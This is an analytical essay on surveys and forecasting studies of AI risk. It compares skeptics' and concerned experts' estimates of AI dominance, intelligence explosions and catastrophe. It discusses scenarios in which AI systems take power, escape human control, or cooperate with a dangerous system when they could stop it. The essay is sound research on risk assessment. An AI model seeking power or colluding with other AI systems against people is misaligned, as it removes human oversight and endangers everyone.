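Some skeptics thought AI would run short of useful training data before it could compete with people in every domain. They expected limited gains from training on more text, and two said they would revise their views if AI could learn from sensory data as humans do. Zoe, a concerned participant, thought that more senses and added mechanisms for long-term planning might bring existing models close to human ability. She and the two skeptics seem to have partly agreed about what AI lacked but disagreed about how hard it would be to add. Gus, another skeptic, doubted that larger versions of existing models would be enough and expected AI to need new ideas about causes and minds.

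Deployment could cause further delays. Ash pointed out that people would need time to adopt AI and then more time to build and adopt whatever AI invented, including any weapon that could kill everyone. Blake thought forecasters underestimate how attached people are to old technology. Quentin, a concerned participant, said the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point was that integrating AI into the economy would take time. The median skeptic gave about a one-in-five chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed.

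AI researchers also seem to expect a delay between when AI can do people's work and when it takes that work over. The 2,778 researchers whom Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed in October 2023 expected the full automation of human labor about 70 years after machines could outperform humans at every task. Some or all of that gap may come from how the questions were worded, but even the full 70 years is only about a fifth of the skeptics' minimum interval.

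### Why the concerned group expects a short interval

The concerned group's main reason was that AI would speed up AI research. Teshi thought human-level AI would soon lead to systems far better than human experts, and that these would speed up progress in ways that hiring more people could not. Ume did not think computing power alone would be enough, but expected clever combinations of existing methods to work if computing power kept growing.

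Kim, a skeptic who doubted that this feedback would run away, borrowed the terms "subcritical" and "supercritical" from nuclear physics. If each improvement in AI makes possible another that is 80% as large, growth is subcritical, and the shrinking improvements add up to five times the first one. If each makes possible another that is 10% larger, growth is supercritical and the total has no such limit. Kim had noted, as a reason to doubt supercritical growth, that companies could already afford more researchers.

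Xander, in the concerned group, replied that good researchers are hard to hire, even for a company with money. The company would have to find talented physicists or mathematicians, persuade them to change careers and spend years training them, but it could copy an AI researcher. He had paid a dollar or two for GPT-4 to write lengthy programs, much less than a person would have charged. Kim had already conceded that AI researchers who were more cost-effective than people would be "a different story." The two therefore disagreed largely about cost, which developers can measure as AI improves.

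The concerned group's case depends on this feedback more than recent progress might suggest. Besides gains in efficiency, Xander described a tenfold gain every two years from higher spending. Ten years of such increases would raise the cost of a $40 million training run to $4 trillion. Developers could not increase spending at that rate for long, so sustained rapid progress would have to come increasingly from better methods and cheaper chips, which AI researchers might help produce.

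But the disagreement about feedback concerned periods much shorter than 405 years. Dean, the skeptic who objected most specifically to Xander's account, still expected the step from human-level to superintelligent AI to take only years. He was describing bottlenecks, not predicting when AI would become dominant, and other skeptics may have expected a longer delay. Still, if Dean was right, slower self-improvement would explain only a small part of a centuries-long interval.

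### Bad outcomes over a thousand years

Participants also forecast a group of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: human extinction caused by AI, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, and very low human well-being. Well-being would count as very low if people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The median country for 2020 to 2022 was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

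| Period | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes in 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a total risk of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Adding the three periods instead gives 39% and 39.6%. The two methods give different totals because medians for separate questions need not add up, but the groups are close either way. They disagree much more about timing, with the concerned group placing about 90% of its total risk before 2100 and the skeptics about 19%.

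The concerned group saw this century as unusually dangerous, as Pascal, one of its members, had guessed. He had also guessed that the skeptics expected the risk to stay fairly constant for several centuries, but their forecasts peak between 2100 and 2200 and then fall to an average of about 2.4 percentage points per century.

These forecasts have encouraged the view that skeptics think AI is dangerous but expect the danger to develop slowly. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter from a career-advice organization, opens with the idea that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. It adds that skeptics tend to expect gradual change, while concerned experts tend to expect more abrupt shifts.

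Much of the agreement comes from counting milder outcomes. The groups' final estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of 167. Including milder outcomes reduces that factor to 4.6, and also extending the deadline to 3023 reduces it to 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, including milder outcomes removes about 70% of the original disagreement, and extending the deadline removes about 24%.

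The two groups also have different outcomes in mind. The skeptics' medians for the separate outcomes before 2100 add up to almost exactly their 7.6%:

- 4% for low well-being because people misuse AI, for example to run a global surveillance state
- 2.5% for low well-being that AI causes without human direction
- 1% for the loss of half the population
- about 0.06% for extinction

More than half of the skeptics' total is therefore about people using AI to make life miserable, which requires neither superintelligence nor an AI takeover. Extinction makes up about two-thirds of the concerned group's total when that group's medians are added in the same way.

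If the skeptics expected the same danger and differed only in expecting it later, they should give extinction a high probability over a thousand years. The survey can't show whether they do, because participants forecast extinction separately only for the years before 2100. The skeptics' 12% for the following century combines extinction by AI with outcomes such as surveillance states, and either could make up most of it.

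### Many AI systems of similar ability

One of the clearest arguments that speed could affect the risk is that many AI systems of similar ability might protect existing institutions. Stella, who was in the concerned group, gave this argument when asked for the skeptics' best ones. She wrote that most stories in which AI kills everyone require a system much smarter than all other agents, not just smarter than people. If progress is smooth, there may be many systems of nearly equal ability at any time.

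Stella gave the example of a superintelligent system trying to hack into military computers. It might fail if many systems almost as capable had an interest in stopping it. She concluded that if progress is smooth by default, existential catastrophe "may be avoided by default."

This argument would give a skeptic good reason to worry less about slow progress, but it depends mostly on the gap between the leading system and its rivals. If AI capability doubled every month, a six-month lead would make the leading system 64 times as capable as its rival, while a one-week lead would make it only about 1.2 times as capable. Fast progress could therefore be fairly safe if competitors stayed close together, and slow progress could be dangerous if one developer built up a long lead.

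The argument also assumes that the other systems would protect people. They might instead cooperate with the dangerous one, or protect institutions that no longer served human interests. Stella offered the argument as the best case for the other side, so it's unclear how much she relied on it herself. Participants weren't asked to estimate the risk assuming smooth progress, so the effect of that assumption on their forecasts is unknown.

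### What the 405-year gap measures

A simple calculation shows how much the timing of dominance might explain. Suppose AI dominance before 2100 would bring a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, roughly the concerned group's overall estimate. If dominance has an even chance of arriving by 2450 and is equally likely to arrive in each year until it does, the chance that it arrives by 2100 is

1 − 0.5^(77/427) ≈ 12%

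The risk by 2100 would then be 12% of 20%, or 2.4%, which is still 20 times the skeptics' final estimate of 0.12%.

On a logarithmic scale, the later date for dominance would account for about two-fifths of the disagreement between the groups. It could account for all of the disagreement if the skeptics gave dominance before 2100 only a 0.6% chance, because 0.6% of 20% is 0.12%. A median date of 2450 is consistent with either figure, so timing could explain a large part of the gap, but the forecasts don't show that it does.

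Even if timing explained all of the disagreement, the delay could have causes other than slow self-improvement. Doubts about training data and the need for new ideas concern AI capability. Progress in robotics depends partly on capability and partly on factories and materials. Adoption, regulation and a decision not to deploy AI are economic and political matters that could hold AI back however fast it improved. In the recorded call with Wesley, Blake said the important question was whether society would allow a catastrophe to happen, and that the pace of AI development was "a very limited proxy" for the answer.

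Participants could also expect AI dominance without expecting it to be dangerous. The skeptic who expected advanced AI to absorb human values also wrote that a vastly superintelligent system would "of course" take power. Some participants did not regard AI dominance as necessarily bad. The concerned group's median forecasts were a better than even chance of dominance by about 2045 but only a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100.

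Other answers do suggest that the concerned group expected powerful AI to change the world more than the skeptics did. The concerned group's median probability that people would deploy powerful AI by 2100 and typically rate their lives above 8 out of 10 was 38%, compared with 13.5% for the skeptics. For ratings between 4 and 8, the medians were 10% and 25.5%. The concerned group gave more probability to both very good and very bad futures, as people would if they expected AI to become extremely powerful soon. The critics' account explains this pattern better than a general tendency toward pessimism does.

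Rosenberg and colleagues never asked directly how long superintelligence would take to follow powerful AI, and they list the skeptics' view of this as a question for further research. A skeptic could have answered "never" to the question about dominance either because they expected superintelligence within a year but trusted people to keep control of it, or because they thought nobody would ever build it.

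## What AI researchers say about an intelligence explosion and extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about both an intelligence explosion and outcomes as bad as human extinction. Hundreds of them answered a question much like the one missing from the 2023 collaboration, about how soon superintelligence would follow powerful AI. AI Impacts invited people based on their published research rather than their opinions, which avoids the collaboration's main weakness.

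In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses from about 4,271 researchers, a response rate of 17%. In 2023 the group added four publication venues and offered participants $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports 2,778 responses to that survey from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes the 2016 rate only as "somewhat higher." The questions hardly changed between surveys, so the answers can be compared.

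### Three questions about an explosion

AI Impacts gave randomly chosen groups of participants different questions about an intelligence explosion. One group read an argument that if AI systems do "nearly all research and development," improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. Under this argument, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. Participants rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct."

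| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Number of people | 232 | 386 | 299 |

The share of surveyed researchers who thought the intelligence explosion argument had at least an about even chance of being correct was 51% in 2016, 54% in 2022 and 53% in 2023. These are majorities only because they include people who chose the middle answer, "about even chance". In 2023, 29% called the argument likely or quite likely, while 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. If the middle answer is grouped with the unlikely ones instead, 71% gave the argument no better than an about even chance.

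The argument is also easier to accept than a forecast of an explosion. It describes what could happen if AI did nearly all research, so someone who expects people to keep doing half of it could still call the argument correct. In a chart caption, however, Grace and colleagues treat the answers as forecasts that progress will become over ten times faster within five years of AI beating humans at everything. The chart also lists its percentages in reverse order, with "quite likely" beside 0–20%.

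The other two versions did ask for forecasts. Participants assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" existed, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then estimated the chance of two further developments. The table gives the 2023 medians.

| Development | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
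| Machines become vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The medians were the same in 2016 and 2022, except that the last figure was 50% in 2016. Typical researchers therefore expected machines to become far better than people within a few decades of matching them, but not within two years. Many skeptics in the 2023 collaboration seemed to expect AI dominance to take centuries, which is much slower, although a machine could be far better than people at every job without dominating them.

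### Four questions about extinction

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports answers to four questions about extinction or something comparable. Nearly everyone answered the question in the top row, which is conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing. Each participant was also meant to answer one of the other three.

| Outcome | People | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
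|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| AI advances do so within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI does so | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. But the median estimate for extinction from losing control was twice as high in both 2022 and 2023. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent. After the 2022 survey, AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to chance, or to people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than the broader event that includes it. Chance became less plausible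 when the gap reappeared in 2023 with at least four times as many people answering each version. Mentioning control seems to make researchers more worried, which gives a little support to the view that disagreement about risk is largely about control.

### What the separate totals can show

In these surveys, about half of the researchers gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance or better of being right, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction was usually 5%. These are totals for separate questions, so they don't show how many researchers gave any particular pair of answers, such as taking an explosion seriously but thinking extinction unlikely.

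They do set limits. If a share *a* of researchers hold one belief and a share *b* hold another, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share holding both ≤ min(a, b)

The overlap can't be larger than the smaller group. Its lower limit is above zero only when the two shares add up to more than 100%, because the excess must be people who belong to both.

In 2023, 53% of the AI researchers surveyed gave the intelligence explosion argument about an even chance or better of being right, and 38% put the risk of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. The share who did both could be anywhere from 0% to 38%. The three invented groups of 100 researchers below all match the published totals.

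| | Explosion and high risk | Explosion only | High risk only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every worried researcher takes an explosion seriously | 38 | 15 | 0 | 47 |
| The two beliefs are unrelated | 20 | 33 | 18 | 29 |
| No worried researcher takes an explosion seriously | 0 | 53 | 38 | 9 |

Critics who attribute high estimates of extinction risk to belief in an intelligence explosion would expect the top row. The bottom row would strongly contradict their explanation. The published totals are not enough to distinguish these cases.

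In the top row, at least 15% of researchers give an explosion an even chance or better and still put the risk below 10%. This is the smallest possible overlap between the 53% who give an explosion those odds and the 62% who put the risk below 10% (53% + 62% − 100% = 15%). So for at least some researchers, giving an explosion an even chance isn't enough to produce a high risk estimate. The minimum overlap depends heavily on which extinction question is used. It is 12% for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, 6% without the deadline, and 2% for loss of control. Only 299 researchers answered the question about the explosion argument, so the 53% could be off by about six points in either direction, and the two smallest minimums might really be zero.

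A similar calculation seems to count against the critics. Since 71% of researchers did not call the explosion argument likely, at least 9% must have put the risk of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more without calling that argument likely. The minimum is 22% if the loss-of-control question is used instead.

But people can fear something they think is unlikely. A researcher might see a 40% chance of an explosion, a 25% risk of extinction if it happened and no risk otherwise, which makes the overall risk 10%. That researcher would count as both worried about extinction and doubtful of an explosion, even though an explosion was their only reason to worry.

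### Who answered both questions

A cross-tabulation, which counts how many people gave each pair of answers, would settle how far the two beliefs go together. It requires enough people who answered both questions, and the random assignment does leave enough. Of the 2,778 participants in 2023, 299 rated the explosion argument and 2,704 estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome. The formula for overlapping beliefs works here too, and it guarantees that at least 225 people did both:

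299 + 2,704 − 2,778 = 225

The true number is probably about 290, because AI Impacts says that the version people received of one question was generally unrelated to the version they received of another. About 140 of the 299 should also have answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment, and about 70 should have answered each of the other two versions. By the same calculation, at least 207 people in 2022 answered about both the argument and extremely bad outcomes.

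With 290 people, a measured correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.12 to 0.12, which would rule out all but a weak relationship. The sample is 13 times the size of the collaboration.

AI Impacts has released the survey's anonymized answers, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of respondents' risk estimates with their views on an intelligence explosion. Grace and colleagues compare risk estimates by region, seniority, workplace and how much respondents had thought about the subject, but not by their views on an explosion. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyzes the survey's forecasts of when AI would reach various milestones, not its risk estimates.

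A cross-tabulation could test only the critics' prediction that worried people are more likely to expect rapid self-improvement. Rosenberg and colleagues asked people to estimate the risk of extinction supposing that AI writes better AI, but AI Impacts didn't ask for an estimate supposing that an explosion had happened. A strong correlation therefore wouldn't show whether belief in an explosion causes the worry. A correlation near zero would be more informative, because it would be hard to explain worried researchers' high estimates by a belief they held no more often than anyone else.

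### Comparisons between years and regions

Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which researchers thought high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. Their mean estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%, and their mean estimate for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. If expecting AI sooner made researchers more worried, these estimates should have risen noticeably.

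This is some evidence that risk estimates don't closely follow expected dates, but it doesn't refute the critics, because their claim is mainly about self-improvement and views on the intelligence explosion argument hardly changed between the two surveys. The comparison is also imprecise. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 149 people answered the general extinction question in 2022, so the survey could easily have missed a rise of three percentage points.

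Regional differences better support a link between expected timing and estimates of extinction risk. Researchers who took their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than researchers from elsewhere. The Asian group's median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% for researchers from North America and Europe. However, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both the Asian and North American groups. Researchers educated in different regions may also differ in other ways, including how they interpret the questions.

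### Tools and agents

Severin Field studied the reasons for expert disagreement more directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He asked 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety concepts, their objections to AI safety and their reactions to arguments for it. Their answers fell into the two clusters mentioned earlier: experts who saw AI as a controllable tool and experts who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The two groups disagreed about how important AI safety was, but 78% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

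Neither outlook requires a particular view about speed. Someone could expect AI to become far superhuman within a year and still think it would do only what people told it, or could expect slow progress toward systems that eventually stop obeying. The clusters therefore fit an explanation based on control better than one based on rapid growth. They are only indirect evidence against the critics, though, because a belief in fast progress could be one reason people doubt that AI will stay controllable.

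Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, which was central to the concerned group's argument in the 2023 collaboration. Many experts who dismiss the danger may therefore be rejecting a vaguer argument than the one that worries their colleagues.

The AI Impacts surveys give mixed evidence about whether people more familiar with the subject are more worried. The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. For extremely bad outcomes, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave more than 10% in one table by Grace and colleagues, but the median for that group is 5% in another. If the tables describe the same people, they can't both be right, because a group in which 71% answer above 10% must have a median above 10%.

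### Selection, framing and vague outcomes

Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted didn't respond, and those who did may have been unusually worried. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but that 58% made up only about 9% of the researchers contacted at a working email address. If every nonrespondent would have given a chance below 5%, the median for everyone contacted would also be below 5%.

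AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that selection was anywhere near this extreme. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress." About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so not many people quit when they saw questions about extinction. The strongest reason is that the median was also 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, who are unlikely to have joined because they were worried about the danger.

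The group also compared samples of respondents and nonrespondents. Women, researchers with at least 1,000 citations, and people who work in industry responded at about two-thirds of the usual rate, while people in Asia responded at 84% of it. Researchers educated in Asia gave the highest extinction estimates, so more responses from them might have raised the overall result.

A strongly self-selected sample can give very different survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending a discussion at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers in that survey. The event question was worded slightly differently, offered ranges instead of a blank, and was asked more than two years later, but people who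 choose to attend an event on AI risk are also probably much more worried than average.

Selection could also distort the relationship between the two beliefs. If some researchers took part because they expected an explosion and others because they feared extinction, the survey would have too many people with only one of these beliefs and too few with neither. The beliefs would then look less connected than they are in the whole field. A cross-tabulation would have this problem too, although the vague invitation should have limited it.

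Framing effects are harder to dismiss. The combined forecast for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away when AI Impacts asked for the year, and 34 years away when it named years and asked for probabilities. Critics also point to the experiment in which members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds.

AI Impacts replies that someone who meant 0.0001% would probably round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that many people gave 10% or more, which would be strange if small percentages were confused attempts to express tiny ones. This is a good argument that the median isn't a product of rounding errors, but it doesn't show that researchers have stable opinions. AI Impacts itself says that researchers' predictions are often inconsistent and should be treated as rough estimates.

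AI Impacts largely accepts the complaint about vague outcomes. "Extremely bad" is broader than extinction, and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" could include a future in which everyone survives under the control of machines. Some participants wrote about dangers other than extinction, and AI Impacts thinks literal extinction may make up only a small part of their estimates. The 5% median therefore isn't directly comparable to the 3% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament. The tournament figure covers only extinction by 2100, while most versions of the survey question have no deadline.

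The vagueness also matters for the critics' claim, because a researcher who fears that governments and companies will slowly hand over their decisions to AI can give a high probability of disempowerment without expecting an intelligence explosion or anyone's death. Unlike the AI Impacts questions, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's 2021 survey could distinguish such a researcher from one who fears a sudden takeover, because it divided the risk among scenarios.

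### Newer evidence

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still lists the results as "coming soon." Other recent evidence covers only parts of the question.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier AI companies. They disagreed about the risks and timing of recursive improvement, and about whether an intelligence explosion was possible. The paper defines an explosion as AI building better AI, "faster and better than the last time," so that capabilities grow exponentially. This is less demanding than Thorstad's definition of the singularity hypothesis. Some of the disagreement over whether an explosion is possible may come from such differences in definition.

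Opinion about the pace of AI development may also have changed. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress and 38% chose faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys used different questions, so the size of any change is uncertain. People can also want a slowdown because they worry about jobs, misuse or concentrated power, without expecting an intelligence explosion or extinction.

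*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It warns of a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." The critics are therefore right that some people who build AI are worried about it at least partly because they think it could soon speed up its own development. But the signers are self-selected. The statement also doesn't mention extinction or give a probability, so people who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and people who put it at 50% could both have signed it.

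## Forecasts of faster AI research and of catastrophe in the same panels

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run several studies in which it asked the same people about faster AI research and about disaster, which is necessary to tell whether those who expect one also expect the other. The smallest study, a pilot with METR (the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals), is the most relevant to the critics' claim because it concerns AI that automates AI research.

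### A threefold acceleration

METR published the pilot's results in August 2025. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters took part. The experts had done machine learning research or had forecast AI progress before, but only one had a doctorate in computer science, so they were not typical AI researchers.

Participants estimated the chance that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023, a threefold acceleration. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Suppose it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, or a millionfold in all. The same growth in two years would be a thousandfold each year.

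It is hard to say when two very different models have "the same performance," so METR imagined a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value. Some participants' written reasons suggested they still understood the question differently.

The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought the supply of computing power was unlikely to grow much faster. They expected any acceleration to come mainly from post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training, for example to make it reason at length.

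The groups nearly agreed when they supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, with medians of 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' extra doubt therefore seems to have been mostly about whether AI would become that good at research, and less about what would follow if it did.

However, this agreement depended on what participants supposed. When they supposed that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts among them thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

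### The harms each group expected

Participants also forecast four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%.

The groups' estimates therefore differed by a factor of 2.5 for acceleration but by a factor of at least 36 for its possible consequences. Even if each group's estimate of harm were proportional to its estimate of acceleration, the disagreement about acceleration would explain at most about a quarter of the disagreement about harm on a logarithmic scale.

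If the critics were right, the experts' and superforecasters' estimates should have converged when both groups assumed the acceleration had happened. METR found that neither a threefold nor a tenfold acceleration closed the gap. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the ratio between them stayed about the same and the gap in percentage points widened. For example, if both groups' estimates tripled, an expert would go from 18% to 54% and a superforecaster from 0.5% to 1.5%.

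An expert's estimate of 18% can rise at most 5.6-fold before it reaches 100%. If a superforecaster's estimate of 0.5% rose by the same proportion, it would still be below 3%. These superforecasters were more like Cleo, who expects people to survive rapid growth, than like Ben, who only doubts that rapid growth will happen.

Part of the remaining gap may still reflect different beliefs about capability. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided. But the superforecasters also doubted that AGI would cause such events, because they expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention. The groups still disagreed under a tenfold acceleration, which should have left less doubt about AI's abilities.

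None of the events is close to extinction, and energy use could double because of an economic boom. The pilot's results agree with the 2023 collaboration's answers about self-improving AI, but the pilot adds only 18 people to the evidence, and METR warns that some medians are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

### Progress and impact in the LEAP panel

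The institute's LEAP panel is much larger. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at frontier companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same monthly surveys. Not everyone answers every survey. In February 2026, 231 experts, 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public responded.

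Three of the surveys, which the institute calls waves, are relevant to the critics' claim. Wave 4, in November and December 2025, covered AI research and development. Wave 8, in April and May 2026, covered AGI and the overall impact of AI, and wave 9, in May and June, covered catastrophe.

The institute designed wave 4 to collect forecasts about the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion, and asked about signs of it such as programming ability, hiring and data centers. The institute's summary gives no probability for an explosion itself. The table compares forecasts from waves 4, 8 and 9. All are medians except the average impact level and the share of each group expecting a positive impact.

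| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of very large data centers, end of 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Three companies with five or fewer employees are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
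| Average impact level of AI in 2040 (scale to 10) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Share expecting a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

Each task length is the time a human expert would need for the task. The forecaster Nate Silver devised the impact scale, which places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

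Superforecasters and experts now give similar forecasts of progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent AI progress the most, and the superforecasters seem to have adjusted. The Forecasting Research Institute compared how the same panelists rated AI's impact in mid-2025 and in spring 2026. The superforecasters' average rating rose by 0.39 levels, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07.

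Experts' forecasts have also been too low. In wave 4, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, only two more than earlier models had solved combined.

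The experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and their median date of 2050 applies only if it does. Combining the two medians gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s.

The table supports the critics in one respect. The superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks soonest and thought a major harm most likely, while the public expected AI to reach that point latest and thought a major harm least likely. But an accident that kills 50 people requires neither superintelligence nor bad goals, and panelists most often expected the harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Faster progress might make such accidents more likely simply because more people would use AI. The superforecasters were also the most likely to expect a positive overall impact, so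 they don't seem to have treated fast progress as a reason for general pessimism.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

Wave 9 included a much worse outcome, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panelists estimated its probability under different scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for the experts.

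| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Without assuming any particular pace of progress, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Assuming slow progress therefore halves the typical expert's estimate for 2050. This partly supports the critics, who predict that worried people will lower their estimates when they assume there is no rapid growth. But most of these experts were not very worried, and someone with a 25% estimate might respond differently.

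Beliefs about progress to 2030 also seem unlikely to create very large disagreements on their own. In the February 2026 wave, the middle half of experts gave rapid progress a probability between 10% and 30%. Suppose two of them agreed that the risk by 2100 was 10% with rapid progress and 2% without it. If one thought rapid progress 10% likely and the other 30%, their overall risk estimates would be 2.8% and 4.4%. Even an expert who was certain of rapid progress would give an estimate only five times as high as one who was certain of slow progress. The medians for existential catastrophe in the 2023 collaboration differed by a factor of about 200.

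The answers between 10% and 30% are not quite probabilities of rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out that the question was really what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. That person should predict 36%, because

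0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The institute corrected its description of the result. Its researchers had worded the question that way because they can score a prediction about the panel in 2030 but can't objectively score a belief about which scenario came true. The superforecaster David Mathers said he had misread the question, and others probably did too. Nobody knows how many panelists gave their own probability of rapid progress.

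The "slow" progress scenario is also faster than it sounds. A commenter on titotal's post noted that it includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, and put the chance of abilities like those in the scenario well below 0.1%. For someone with that view, the experts' 2% is an estimate for a world of surprisingly fast progress.

If the experts who linked rapid AI progress to higher risk were only imagining a world with more conflict in general, their estimates of the risk from causes other than AI should rise too. With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 15% from all causes and 10% from AI, which leaves about 5% for everything else. With slow progress, the median expert put the risk from AI at 2% and attributed roughly 30% of the total to AI. That implies a total of about 6.7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. Most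 of the extra risk therefore seems to come from AI. This calculation from medians is rough, and some panelists argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it.

### Catastrophes of different sizes

LEAP's catastrophe figures are best compared with the tournament's question about the death of a tenth of humanity, not the one about extinction. The tournament's AI experts gave a median 12% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, slightly higher than LEAP's experts gave even if progress is rapid. If the two groups understood the question similarly, the tournament's experts were more worried for some reason other than expecting rapid progress by 2030. The panels recruited their experts differently, which may explain more of the difference than any change of opinion between 2022 and 2026.

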